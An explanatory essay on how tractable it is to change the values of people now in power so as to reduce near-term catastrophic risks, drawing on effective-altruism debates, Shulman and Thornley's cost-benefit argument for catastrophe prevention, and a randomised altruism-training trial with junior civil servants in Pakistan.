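# Spreading values to people now in power to reduce near-term catastrophic threats: how tractable it is

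## What it means to spread values to people in power

Values spreading means deliberately trying to change what people value for its own sake, rather than what they believe to be true. It is also called moral advocacy, and Tobias Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017) uses the two terms interchangeably. Abolitionists practised it long before anyone wrote about it under either name. Much of the recent writing comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. This writing tends to focus on society at large and the distant future. One example is *Promoting positive values*, a short profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It suggests that people who want to do this work find a platform, for instance as journalists or academics. 80,000 Hours rates the field only "sometimes recommended" because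 it knows of fewer good openings there than in its top-priority problems.

A narrower version of spreading values aims at people in power, meaning heads of government, ministers, legislators, senior officials, judges and heads of AI companies whose decisions now directly affect a catastrophic risk. Near-term threats are catastrophes from AI, engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons that could happen within about ten to twenty years. Educating children would take too long to affect these threats, since a fifteen-year-old today will be thirty-five at most when the period ends, and few people hold high office by that age. The open questions are whether anyone can change what adults already in power care about, and whether doing so would reduce the risk.

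### A forum exchange about schools

The question came up beneath an essay on another subject, Jack Malde's *Are we neglecting education?* (2020), which argued that effective altruists should promote the teaching of philosophy in schools. Malde posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 July 2020 under the name JKM. He thought philosophy lessons might make children more altruistic and more willing to care about animals and future generations. Better values would matter most if society were about to lock in its values for a very long time, either in a constitution or when a superintelligent AI arrives.

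Malde raised an objection to his own case. Humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it has the technology to destroy itself but lacks the wisdom to be sure of avoiding that. If so, resources should go to reducing the danger now, and slower work on improving future decision-makers can wait. Malde found this view credible, but he answered that effective altruists already devote most of their effort to direct work against such dangers and could redirect some of it.

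Michael Aird replied on 1 August under the name MichaelA. He had taught for two years and was about seven months into research on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He wrote that even if extinction is the main danger, promoting values might help prevent it, because people who cared about future generations and had "the virtue of prudently attending to low-probability, high-stakes risks" could direct more resources to preventing extinction. He also raised the main reservation, which is that if the dangerous period is short and has already begun, promoting values is probably slower than improving AI safety or biosecurity directly. He added that he was describing a plausible view and did not necessarily hold it.

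Malde agreed the next day and distinguished two things that his essay had conflated. He said philosophy in schools would have an effect only after a few decades, when today's children reached influential positions, and even then the effect might be modest in the short run. But there might be "some values spreading we can do now to those who are currently in power". He was unsure how tractable this would be. He guessed that current work on AI safety and biosecurity already involves some of it, but nobody in the thread tested this. On 3 August Aird largely agreed, and repeated that promoting values tends to produce benefits more slowly than many (though not all) other ways of improving the long-term future. The exchange on this point ended there, and neither man cited evidence about politicians or officials.

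Baumann came close to the same idea three years earlier. He compared moral advocacy with direct efforts to shape new technologies, and tentatively judged that direct efforts could achieve more in the best case but that good ways to make them were harder to find. He suggested combining the two by shaping the values of the people who shape technology.

### Tractability

Tractability is how much of a problem a given amount of extra effort solves. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls this "solvability" and measures it by the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the direct effort would be expected to solve. Solving the whole problem scores 8 points, and the score drops by two points for each tenfold decrease in that fraction, reaching 0 at a ten-thousandth. Because the score uses the expected fraction, a project with a one-in-ten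 chance of solving everything scores the same as a project certain to solve a tenth. This way of scoring suits efforts to persuade a single leader, which are likely to achieve either a great deal or nothing.

80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest of its factors to score, because it requires a guess about the future, while the others mostly require measurement. It warns that doubling the direct effort on a problem solves less when people in adjacent fields already do most of the useful work, since they have tried many of the promising approaches. If Malde guessed correctly that biosecurity experts already press ministers to care about future victims, a new organisation founded for that purpose would start with the harder cases. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. Persuading the three officials who control a vaccine budget will seem more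 tractable than improving the values of governments, so comparing the two is little help in judging which method works.

### Value, belief and incentive

A health minister may do nothing to prepare her country for a pandemic because of her values (what she cares about), her beliefs (what she thinks is true) or her incentives (what she gains or loses by acting). She may care little about the deaths of strangers after she has left office. She may care, but think modern hospitals have made a pandemic on the scale of 1918 impossible. Or she may care and understand the risk, but stand to lose her post if she moves money from surgical waiting lists to a stockpile that nobody may need before the next election. An observer who sees only that she hasn't prepared can't tell which of these is the reason.

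Each cause needs a different remedy. A briefing from an epidemiologist helps a minister who does not know about the threat, but not one who knows and does not care. If the political parties agree to share the blame for the spending, that changes her incentive without changing her values. Spreading values addresses the cause only if she does not care. If she acts as soon as somebody shows her the figures, she already had the value, and the persuader gave her a belief. More than one cause can be present, in which case removing one may have no visible effect. People disagree about whether real leaders lack the knowledge, the incentive or the values to act.

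In practice, persuasion mixes values and empirical beliefs. One of the values Baumann lists as candidates for spreading is that people should reduce the risk of futures with suffering on a vast scale. He notes that spreading it also takes empirical arguments that such futures are less improbable than they seem. The same is true of prudence about unlikely disasters, which Aird discusses. If a minister and her adviser both put the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next decade at one in fifty, but only the adviser thinks this justifies spending a billion, they differ in a value, namely how much an unlikely disaster should count. If the minister instead puts the chance at one in a hundred thousand, they differ in a belief. A speech urging her to take unlikely disasters seriously might change either one, and her later spending would not show which.

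### The chain of steps

For values spreading to lower a risk, several things have to go right in turn. Baumann names three assumptions behind moral advocacy in general: that it increases the number of people who hold the values, that better values lead to better actions, and that human values have some influence over the future. The psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion much more finely, into twelve steps that begin with exposure to a message and attention to it, as the Communication Initiative recounts. With a person in power and a near-term threat, six steps are enough:

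- **r**: the effort reaches the person;
- **c**: the person changes;
- **i**: the person has influence on a decision that bears on the threat;
- **u**: the person uses that influence;
- **l**: the change lasts long enough for the decision to take effect and stay in force;
- **d**: the decision lowers the risk.

If each letter stands for the probability of its step, given that all the earlier steps have held, then the probability that the whole chain holds is

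P = r × c × i × u × l × d

No factor can exceed 1, so P can never exceed the smallest of the six. Suppose five steps each have a probability of 0.9 and the sixth, say influence on the decision, has 0.05. The product is about 0.03. Making the five strong steps perfectly certain raises it only to 0.05. Raising the weak step from 0.05 to 0.25 brings it to about 0.15. Effort spent on a more moving message is therefore nearly worthless if the listener has no say. A chain without any very weak step also fails more often than one might expect: six steps at 0.8 give 0.26. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

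Change (c) depends on who else is talking to the person. Baumann discusses Paul Christiano's argument that spreading values is often a zero-sum game, because other groups respond by spreading opposing values and cancel out the effect. Baumann doubts this for values such as general altruism, which few people oppose. But a minister deciding on a costly regulation may well also hear from people who oppose it.

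The terms for influence and its use (i and u) separate conviction from the ability to act on it. Fishbein and Cappella (2006) make a similar distinction in *Role of Theory in Effective Health Communications*. In their model, people who intend to do something will very probably do it if they have the necessary skills and nothing in their surroundings prevents it. For a legislator, those surroundings include party whips, coalition partners and courts.

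The required duration (l) is shorter here than in the usual debate about moral advocacy. One standard objection in that debate is that values drift back to an equilibrium, so today's advocacy has no effect on the far future. Baumann answers that advocacy still matters if the people it moved do something valuable in the meantime, such as helping to shape advanced AI. To reduce a near-term threat, the new value only has to last until the decision is made and carried out, though a successor who does not share it may still reverse the decision.

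The formula leaves out three things. First, a high value for one factor may come with a low value for another. The people easiest to reach may have the least influence, and a politician persuaded by one conversation may be persuaded back by the next. Second, the last step can cause harm, because a leader newly alarmed about pathogens might fund research that creates dangerous ones. Third, every step may succeed without changing the outcome. The minister might have built the stockpile anyway because a neighbouring country had just suffered an outbreak. The effort should be credited only with the difference from the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it.

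The number of people an advocate addresses also matters. An advocate who addresses the public can accept a small P, since Baumann thinks that convincing a small minority may achieve much of the benefit. A small P is more of a problem with a head of government, who is one person and may grant the advocate only one meeting.

### Three kinds of evidence

A randomised trial assigns people to a treatment or a comparison group by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment. If a civil service drew lots for places on a course about concern for others, a questionnaire afterwards could help show whether officials changed, and a record of their decisions could help show whether they acted on it. The result would be an average, so it would not identify which officials changed. The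 method also needs many comparable people and outcomes common enough to count, so researchers cannot use it to study presidents or to measure effects on catastrophes.

What a trial tests depends on its comparison group. In the discussion under *Are we neglecting education?*, a commenter called Khorton noted that children seem to benefit from most new programmes because teachers put more effort and enthusiasm into a programme while somebody is studying it. Khorton asked how one could tell that philosophy did better than an extra hour a week of religious education. Similarly, if officials who take a course are compared with colleagues who stayed at their desks, any difference could come from the course's content, the break from work or the attention of the organisers. Comparing them with colleagues who took an equally lively course on another subject would isolate the effect of the content.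 What the researchers measure also matters. Malde cites a Scottish study in which gains in reasoning from philosophy classes were still present two years later, but he found little research on moral growth and no direct evidence about concern for future generations.

A within-person comparison looks at the same person's decisions before and after an event, such as a judge's rulings before and after a course. Traits that stay constant, such as the judge's upbringing or temperament, cannot explain a change in her rulings, but anything else that changed at the same time could. A new statute may have altered every judge's rulings that year, or she may have signed up because her views were already changing. Researchers can deal with the first problem by comparing her with colleagues who had not yet attended. The second is harder, and they have to look for signs that her rulings began to shift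 before she took the course.

Neither method works for a decision that one leader made once. Historians and political scientists study such decisions with process tracing, which tests explanations against documents that show who knew, said and decided what, and when. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests for this evidence. For example, a leader might ban a weapon after talking to a scientist, and the hypothesis might be that the talk led to the ban by changing what she cared about.

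| Test | Evidence to look for | If it turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | She praised the scientist in public | Hypothesis slightly more plausible | Hypothesis slightly weaker |
| Hoop | The talk came before her decision | Hypothesis survives, unproven | Hypothesis fails |
| Smoking gun | That night's diary gives the victims as her new reason for a ban | Strong confirmation | Hypothesis somewhat weaker |
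| Doubly decisive | Full records show her reversal after the talk and exclude every other reason | Confirmation, and rival explanations fail | Hypothesis fails |

Collier warns that social scientists can seldom rule out an explanation for good. He also insists on careful description before discussing causes, and one of his examples concerns a value. Nina Tannenwald argued that horror at the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 grew into a taboo, which strongly influenced American decisions not to use them in later crises. She first had to establish whether the horror occurred, how far it spread, and whether it amounted to a taboo.

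Rival explanations do not always exclude each other. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) credits Zaks with the point that two causes may contribute independently to the same outcome, so proving one does not test the other. If a memo showed that the leader's generals had come to think the weapon useless, she would have had another reason for the ban, but the scientist might still have influenced her too. When documents are missing, TASO's *Process tracing briefing* advises researchers to judge in each case whether absence of evidence amounts to evidence of absence. If the archive is open and complete but doesn't mention the scientist, that counts against the hypothesis. The lack of evidence means very little if the leader left office last year and her papers are still closed.

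## Whether leaders lack values, knowledge or incentives

Changing what leaders care about can reduce a threat only if their present values are part of the problem. Effective altruists have debated since at least 2013 whether promoting values does more good than preventing human extinction. Nearly all of that debate concerns the far future. Some of the arguments also apply to near-term threats, where at least one supports the opposite conclusion.

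### Promoting values or preventing extinction

In 2013, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued that promoting values is often better than working to prevent extinction. He reasoned that almost everyone already wants to avoid extinction, because people do not want to die or to lose their children and everything they have built, so governments will spend billions on safeguards. He expected it to be easier to win more support for a value that few people hold, because few people are promoting it. His example was the wish to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible, which most people find boring or pointless.

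He put this into a simple formula. Let S be the chance that humanity survives and spreads into space, N the number of people competing to shape that future, and U the number of them who hold the rare value. If each competitor has an equal chance of deciding the outcome, someone who holds the value will judge the future to be worth

S × U/N

Work against extinction raises S by X per cent, and promoting the value raises U by Y per cent. The product of S and U rises by X per cent in the first case and Y per cent in the second, so the choice depends only on which is larger. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with several million dollars would be lucky to achieve an X of 0.1, but might well achieve a Y of 1, 5 or 10. The advantage of promoting the value shrinks as the value becomes popular. Fifty thousand converts would multiply a following of 5,000 elevenfold, but would add only 0.1 per cent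 to a following of 50 million.

For a minister deciding about pandemics, this arithmetic supports the opposite conclusion. Almost everyone wants to avoid mass death, so Y is small. Tomasik anticipated the objection that governments would spend more if people cared as much as he claimed. He replied that much of the relevant work goes by other names, such as biosecurity and nuclear non-proliferation, and that spending would rise once smaller catastrophes began to happen. If he was right, leaders lack experience of disaster more than they lack concern. Fewer leaders may have the prudence about unlikely disasters that Aird had in mind, so Y could be larger for that value.

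Paul Christiano replied two months later in *Against moral advocacy* (2013). He called it far-fetched that anyone could change society's long-term values, but his main objection was that doing so would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. He based this on the zero-sum argument that Baumann disputes. He also gave a practical reason, which *Considerations for growing the pie* quotes. He was glad to work on a cause "which most people believe to be good", because other people then approve of the work and help with it.

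Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that groups with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until the winner takes everything. Suppose two parties have even chances of winning control of a $10 billion budget, which one would spend on vaccines and the other on hospitals, and the fight would cost each of them $1 billion. Splitting the budget would give each party $5 billion, the same amount it would win on average by fighting, and save it the $1 billion. The split is better still if the first few billion dollars spent on each cause do the most good.

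Tomasik later added a note to his April essay saying that he now disagreed with it insofar as it encouraged people to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other but both would do better if both cooperated. He had resisted Christiano's arguments at first and then found them more persuasive. He still thought that everyone should welcome the use of arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, but that purely promoting one's own side wastes resources that could go to shared projects. Baumann makes a similar distinction, and objects on grounds of cooperation only to the part of advocacy that does not help people reflect.

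This distinction applies to current officials. An adviser might ask a minister how many of her constituents' deaths she would accept to save a given sum, then show her that her current budget would allow far more. That helps her act on values she already has. Pressing her to rank people who do not yet exist above her own voters is promotion, and others will press her the other way. Christiano's worry about contests also applies, but a company that opposes paying for pandemic prevention will talk to the minister about jobs and costs, so that contest is mostly over beliefs and incentives.

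### Objections from urgency and tractability

Michael Dickens gave his entire 2014 donation budget to an animal charity, when he generally agreed that spreading values was the most important thing to do. By September 2015, when he posted on the EA Forum, he favoured work to prevent extinction, though without much confidence. He found no obvious flaw in Tomasik's arithmetic, but its inputs came from intuition rather than evidence about how easily values change.

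One of his objections was overconfidence. He wrote that even if he had reflected on his values more carefully than 99.9 per cent of people, about seven million others had reflected as carefully, and many of them disagreed with him. He also thought preventing the collapse of civilisation was more urgent, because values were probably improving anyway and there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance of collapse within a hundred years. People with very different values can agree on survival, and surviving leaves time to work out which values are right.

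Hardly anyone thinks preventing mass death is a mistake, so the worry about overconfidence is a weak objection to asking a minister to do it. The argument from urgency, which Aird also raised, is stronger over twenty years than over a thousand. Dickens also noted that animal charities can check, with difficulty, whether people eat less meat, but have little evidence that anyone's underlying concern for animals has changed. Anyone trying to persuade a cabinet would have the same problem. He thought work on small, influential groups, such as persuading AI researchers to care about animals, might be much more effective, but he knew of nobody doing it.

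Jacy Reese Anthis came to the opposite conclusion about priorities in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018). He tentatively preferred widening the range of beings people care about to technical work on AI. He acknowledged that some people spread values to benefit the near future, but he considered only the far future. The counterargument he found most compelling was that technical research might be more tractable than social change.

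In *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, posted in March 2025, David Manheim based his whole case on tractability. He argued that the likely sources of extinction are well known and that biosecurity and AI safety offer clear places to act on them, while improving the future beyond survival has no such starting points. Many interventions would help in some futures and do harm in others, nobody knows the relative probabilities, and there is little historical precedent for steering a civilisation over centuries. The opposing case rests on scale. According to Forethought's *Better Futures*, if humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving but would achieve only 1 per cent of its potential value, the shortfall in quality is almost 10,000 times as great a problem as the risk of not surviving. Neither argument has much bearing on whether a president should fund vaccines this year.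 Manheim's doubts concern effects over centuries, and persuading the president would be one way of acting on a risk he considers tractable.

The comments under his post deal more directly with people in power. Nick Laing listed successful efforts to improve the future, including the abolition of slavery, nuclear treaties and the ban on poison gas, and thought most had needed community organising and protest. Manheim replied that this strongly overstated the role of organising compared with changes in elite consensus, since several of the changes happened without any protest. Laing answered that for women's suffrage, civil rights and free HIV treatment, protest may have forced elites to act against their own views. Both accepted that it is very hard to know what would have happened otherwise. If Manheim is right about even a few of these cases, persuading a small elite can sometimes be enough,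 but we cannot tell from a list of outcomes whether the elites changed their values or calculated that they would gain.

People may not need to share values to reduce near-term catastrophic threats. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* attributes much apparent moral disagreement to disagreement about facts, and notes that people with very different worldviews all want health and wealth, because these serve almost any goal. Forethought infers that such agreement is shallow and may not last. Shallow agreement is enough for pandemic policy, because leaders with very different values all need their people alive.

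### The cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to subjects such as road safety and pollution. Presidents since Reagan have required it for major regulations. A programme passes if its cost is lower than

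people protected × fall in each person's probability of death × value placed on a life

Economists derive the value placed on a life from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A programme that cut the probability of death by 0.1 percentage point for each of 330 million Americans would prevent 330,000 expected deaths. At $10 million each, preventing them is worth $3.3 trillion.

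Shulman and Thornley are more cautious in their own calculation. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so if everyone is equally exposed, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in one. They assume that their programme would cut the probability of such a catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points, which cuts each American's probability of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.

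Cost-benefit analysis discounts future benefits, counting them for less than present ones. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounted at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate that federal guidance prescribes. This reduces the benefit from $1.27 trillion to $646 billion, against a cost of under $400 billion. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if the analysis counts only those people. Shulman and Thornley consider all of these inputs too pessimistic, and also give a calculation with inputs they find more reasonable.

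| Input or result | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability of catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value placed on a life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Discounted benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar, at a cost of $400 billion | $1.60 | About $20 |

The measures they price total $319.6 billion over ten years. The largest is the Biden administration's 2023 biodefence request of $88.2 billion over five years, which they double to cover the full ten. A national system for finding new pathogens in wastewater and waterways adds $122.4 billion. They allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear measures and AI safety, and $80 million a year for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention.

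The fall in risk is much harder to check than the cost. Shulman and Thornley claim that, in a large set of imagined worlds that fit the present evidence, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar. They take most of their estimates of the danger from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over a century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade. To meet that bar, the programme would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk per decade. If the true risk were a tenth as high, it would have to remove more than half.

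The cautious version has little room for error. If the programme cut the risk by 0.05 points instead of 0.1, the benefit would be $323 billion, too little for the programme to pass. With the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, the same cut would be worth $805 billion, enough to pass. The result also covers the package as a whole, so a wasteful item could pass alongside good ones.

Their argument about ordinary pandemics is stronger because it doesn't rely on an estimate of an unprecedented event. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual risk of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. The world has had about one pandemic that bad per century, which suggests a risk of 1 per cent a year, so the measures would need to cut that risk by a fifth.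 One event per century is weak evidence, but someone sceptical about the risks from engineered plagues and rogue AI can still accept this argument.

### The remaining role for longtermist values

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to press governments only for what this test and citizens' own moral commitments support. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to make enormous sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, perhaps cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and voters would remove it. Shulman and Thornley also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because precautions overlap. Suppose, for example, that a pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance lowers the total by half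 a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

They see two uses for longtermist values, neither of which requires officials to change their own. The first is to build public support for measures that do little for people alive now, such as refuges where a few survivors could later rebuild civilisation. If longtermists persuade citizens to want these measures, governments should count what citizens are willing to pay for them. At $5 a year per American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year. The second is to motivate campaigners. People who campaign for a safer world give up a great deal and receive only a small share of the benefit, so those who care unusually strongly about others are the most likely to do it.

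Shulman and Thornley cite a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber as evidence that the public is open to longtermist appeals. In the survey, 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These are answers to a questionnaire, and the prompts may have changed what people noticed more than what they valued. Shulman and Thornley also cite environmentalism as a precedent, but it took about six decades to grow from a fringe movement into a major moral priority, which is too slow for a near-term threat. *Effective altruism in a non-ideal world*, however, recommends appealing to the values people already hold, and suggests that longtermist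 appeals will probably fail outside effective altruism.

### Why governments do not act

If the programme is worth more than it costs to people alive now, the failure to fund it needs explaining. Shulman and Thornley mention several barriers. Many people find it hard to grasp how likely or how large a catastrophe could be. The benefits are spread thinly over everyone, so few people gain by working for them. Politicians and regulators have little incentive to act, and a public that does not know about the risks will not reward them. Short terms of office make this worse, because a leader pays for the stockpile now and a successor may get the benefit. Voters also rarely thank anyone for preventing a disaster.

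Shulman and Thornley's list omits indifference, which the cost-benefit test does not rule out. The test adds up a programme's value to all citizens, but a leader decides by its value to her. In the cautious calculation, each American pays about $1,200 for safety worth about $2,000. A president who cared only about herself would also gain about $2,000, which is trivial compared with the risk of losing an election. Shulman and Thornley therefore show that a leader does not need longtermist values to support the programme, but she may still need to care about strangers.

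She would not need to care much about strangers. If she valued each stranger's life at a thousandth of her own, the 181,500 expected lives would together matter to her about 180 times as much as her own life. Few people's concern grows in proportion to the number of lives at stake, but a leader who believed the figures and still did nothing would probably have to be nearly indifferent or face serious political damage. She might also have a better use for the money, since a programme that returns $1.60 per dollar passes a cost-benefit test but is a worse use of money than one that returns $5.

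Since COVID-19, simple ignorance has been a weak explanation for leaders' failure to prepare for pandemics. A draft of President Biden's Build Back Better Act included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, but that money was cut before the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Every member of Congress must have known that pandemics happen. Some may have thought the next one was a century away, others may have traded the money for something their voters wanted more, and others may not have cared, but we can't tell from the vote which of these reasons applied.

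Disbelief in the threat is the easiest explanation for inaction to test. A researcher can ask officials in private how likely they think a catastrophe is, and an official who says 1 per cent in the next decade and still does nothing is not held back by disbelief. Public declarations are weaker evidence because they are so easy to make, and these include signatures on statements such as the one on AI that campaigners have put to British politicians.

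To test the effect of short terms, researchers could compare leaders who face an election soon with leaders who do not, but they would have to separate fear of voters from impatience for results. If voters are the obstacle, a president in her final term should do more, because she has no election to fear. If she cares only about what happens while she is in office, she should do less as her time runs out. If diffuse benefits are the obstacle, officials should act once somebody organises the beneficiaries or the parties agree to share the blame, even if the officials' beliefs and values stay the same.

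Indifference is easiest to detect when acting would be easy. A health minister who believes in the danger could order laboratories to report accidents, with little money or effort and no lobby opposing her. If she does not, the incentives in the other explanations cannot be the reason, though she may have had no time to think about it. This test still infers a value from inaction, so a randomised trial would be stronger. It could give some officials the risk figures, some an appeal to care about the victims, some a promise of public credit and some nothing. If only the appeal changed their decisions, they probably lacked values rather than knowledge or incentives. The appeal would have to contain no new facts, since otherwise it might work by changing beliefs.

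## Altruism training for junior officials in Pakistan

The closest thing to such a trial took place in Pakistan, where three economists tried to make one year's intake of civil servants more altruistic. *Altruism in Governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports that officials who watched an 18-minute lecture on the usefulness of empathy gave more away in economic games, agreed more often to donate blood and were more likely to visit an orphanage. If the result holds, a government could train every new official for almost nothing. But the lecturer appealed to the officials' career interests, each group had only about 53 people, and the economists have since removed a much larger claim that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

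### The officials and the lectures

The people Mehmood and colleagues call "junior deputy ministers" were career civil servants, not politicians. They were mostly in their twenties, and had just passed a competitive entrance examination and begun compulsory training at an academy. The sample was all 213 recruits from one year, who were going into the administrative service, the police, the tax authority, the foreign service and other branches. Some will eventually hold real power. In a survey of an earlier intake, 70 per cent said they joined for the perks and power rather than to serve the public.

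A random-number generator assigned each official to one of four recorded lectures, all by the same lecturer:

- **usefulness** (53 officials): empathy helps your career;
- **malleability** (54): empathy is not fixed and can grow;
- **combined** (53): both messages;
- **placebo** (53): basic macroeconomics, such as the definition of GDP.

In the usefulness lecture, the lecturer asked why highly profitable firms score well on empathy and why Google trains its staff in it. She described research in which empathetic managers had happier employees and higher sales, and praised a Pakistani official known for getting things done and for helping junior colleagues. She concluded that empathy was the right thing to do and "the most sensible thing to do for your performance". In the malleability lecture, she told stories of people who had changed drastically, including early enemies of Islam who became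 its champions.

The training took place online because the officials were at home during the pandemic. The academy threatened to discipline anyone who shared the material. The officials watched the lecture and wrote a short summary of it. Two weeks later they joined a two-hour live session, in which they discussed the lecture for ten minutes with others from the same arm, heard a 50-minute talk on emotional intelligence and played 12 economic games.

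About two months after the lecture, volunteers from a blood bank in Lahore phoned the officials with a genuine, urgent request for blood. At three months, the researchers used a second random draw to give each official either *Mindsight*, a popular book on cultivating empathy, or an econometrics textbook. Officials had to write two essays on the book they received, with prizes for the best. The researchers also obtained academy records of the officials' marks at six months and of two field trips held four to six months after the lecture. On each trip, officials could choose between a charitable activity and a talk by a senior bureaucrat.

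### What changed

In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to another person, who has no say. In the charity game, the player can give up money to buy measles vaccine through UNICEF. Mehmood and colleagues scored both games on a scale from 0 to 1, shown here as 0 to 100. Their estimates adjust for characteristics such as age, income and examination scores.

| Outcome | Placebo arm | Usefulness arm, difference from placebo | Combined arm, difference from placebo |
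|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game score | 49.8 | +6.0 | −1.8 |
| Charity game score | 60.4 | +20.3 | −5.5 |
| Agreed to give blood | 19.2% | +21.3 points | +8.8 points |
| Made an appointment to give blood | 15.4% | +26.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Chose the orphanage visit | 26.4% | +49.4 points (about +20 in the text) | +2.2 points |
| Chose to volunteer in a poor school | 35.8% | +23.6 points | +5.9 points |

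All the differences in the usefulness column are statistically significant, but none in the combined column are. The malleability lecture had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Officials in the usefulness arm also cooperated more in games that reward cooperation and appeared to lie less about the roll of a die. Their course marks were about half a standard deviation higher than the placebo arm's for teamwork and soft skills, but hardly differed for research methods. Mehmood and colleagues compare the gains in altruism with those from a year of mentoring for German schoolchildren, though it would be surprising if one short lecture and some homework had as large an effect.

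In the calls about donating blood, a random half of the officials were told that the blood bank needed their blood type, and the rest were told only that it needed blood. The whole increase in agreement came from the specific requests. Officials in the usefulness arm were about 50 percentage points more likely to agree than those in the placebo arm when the caller named their type, and about 3 points less likely when the caller did not. Mehmood and colleagues infer that the lecture made officials want to help where their help would be useful.

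That inference relies on very few people, since only about 26 officials in the usefulness arm would have received each kind of call. The difference between the two kinds of call was statistically significant only for agreeing to give blood. For making an appointment, the difference was 30 points with a standard error of nearly 21, which could easily be chance. Mehmood and colleagues write that blood donations doubled, but they measured what officials agreed to on the telephone and do not report how many gave blood.

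The orphanage figures contradict each other. In the text, Mehmood and colleagues describe an increase of about 20 points in the usefulness arm, or 80 per cent over the placebo arm, but their main table of field results gives 49 points. The 49 looks like a misprint, because it would put the usefulness arm 47 points above the combined arm, and the table's p-value for that difference, 0.087, is far too large for such a gap. However, an appendix table that uses different controls also gives 49 points, with a p-value that fits. A reader can't tell which figure is correct, but both favour the usefulness arm.

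### Whether a value changed

The lecturer told officials that empathy would bring them happier staff, better results and a more successful career. These are claims about incentives, so a trainee who cared only about promotion could accept them all and start behaving more kindly without caring any more about orphans than before.

Most of the outcomes would look the same whether a trainee had come to care about others or only saw empathy as a skill worth practising. The academy supervised the games, organised the field trips and awarded the marks, so an ambitious official had reason to look empathetic in all of them. The blood-bank calls are better evidence, because the request came from a stranger and the answer didn't seem to affect promotion. But an official who only wanted to practise the skill might still have agreed.

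The three economists have described the theory behind this arm in different ways. *Training Effective Altruism* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2022), a working paper with many of the same results, presented the lecture as a test of the ideas of Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for arguing that people should make real sacrifices to help strangers. In *Altruism and Policy*, a plan for analysing later data from the trial, the same arm represents "Trivers's reciprocal altruism", the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that animals help others who are likely to return the favour. By 2024 the economists were calling it the "utility of empathy". Trivers's theory fits the script much better than Singer's ideas do.

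Officials who help people for their own benefit will do so where they expect to benefit, for example with colleagues and on visible local projects. If the lecture worked by promising such a benefit, its effect should be weakest for catastrophic threats such as pandemics, which officials are seldom thanked for preventing. An appeal to care about victims for their own sake might do better, but none of the four arms included one.

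Two of the games measured patience and risk aversion, which are closer to the attitudes that matter for rare disasters, and the lecture had no detectable effect on either. On patience, the usefulness arm scored 0.1 points lower than the placebo arm on a 100-point scale, and the margin of error rules out a change of more than about 4 points either way. On risk aversion, the difference was 0.2 points, but the margin was nearly 10, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Such games usually involve the player's own money, and a person can be impatient for a bonus while caring a great deal about future generations. Still, Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that officials who became more generous also became more far-sighted or more cautious.

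### Why the combined lecture failed

Officials in the combined arm also heard that empathy would help their careers, yet they behaved much like the placebo arm. Mehmood and colleagues explain this with a model of self-image by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which the amount a person helps is

a = (v + w × y) / k + m / (1 + θ² × y²)

Here v is how much she cares about helping for its own sake, y is the outside reward for helping, w is how much she wants that reward, and k is the cost. The second part is the benefit to her image, where m is how much she wants to be seen as caring and θ is how hard it is to judge her motives from her actions.

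In this account, the usefulness lecture raises y. This makes helping more attractive to an official, but helping then does less for her image, because observers may suspect she is doing it for the reward. If she wants the reward enough, she still helps more overall. The malleability lecture raises θ, because if anyone can become empathetic, observers learn less from one good deed about who she really is. She then has less reason to do it. When an official hears both lectures, the two effects may cancel out. Neither lecture changes v, the only part of the model that corresponds to caring about others for their own sake.

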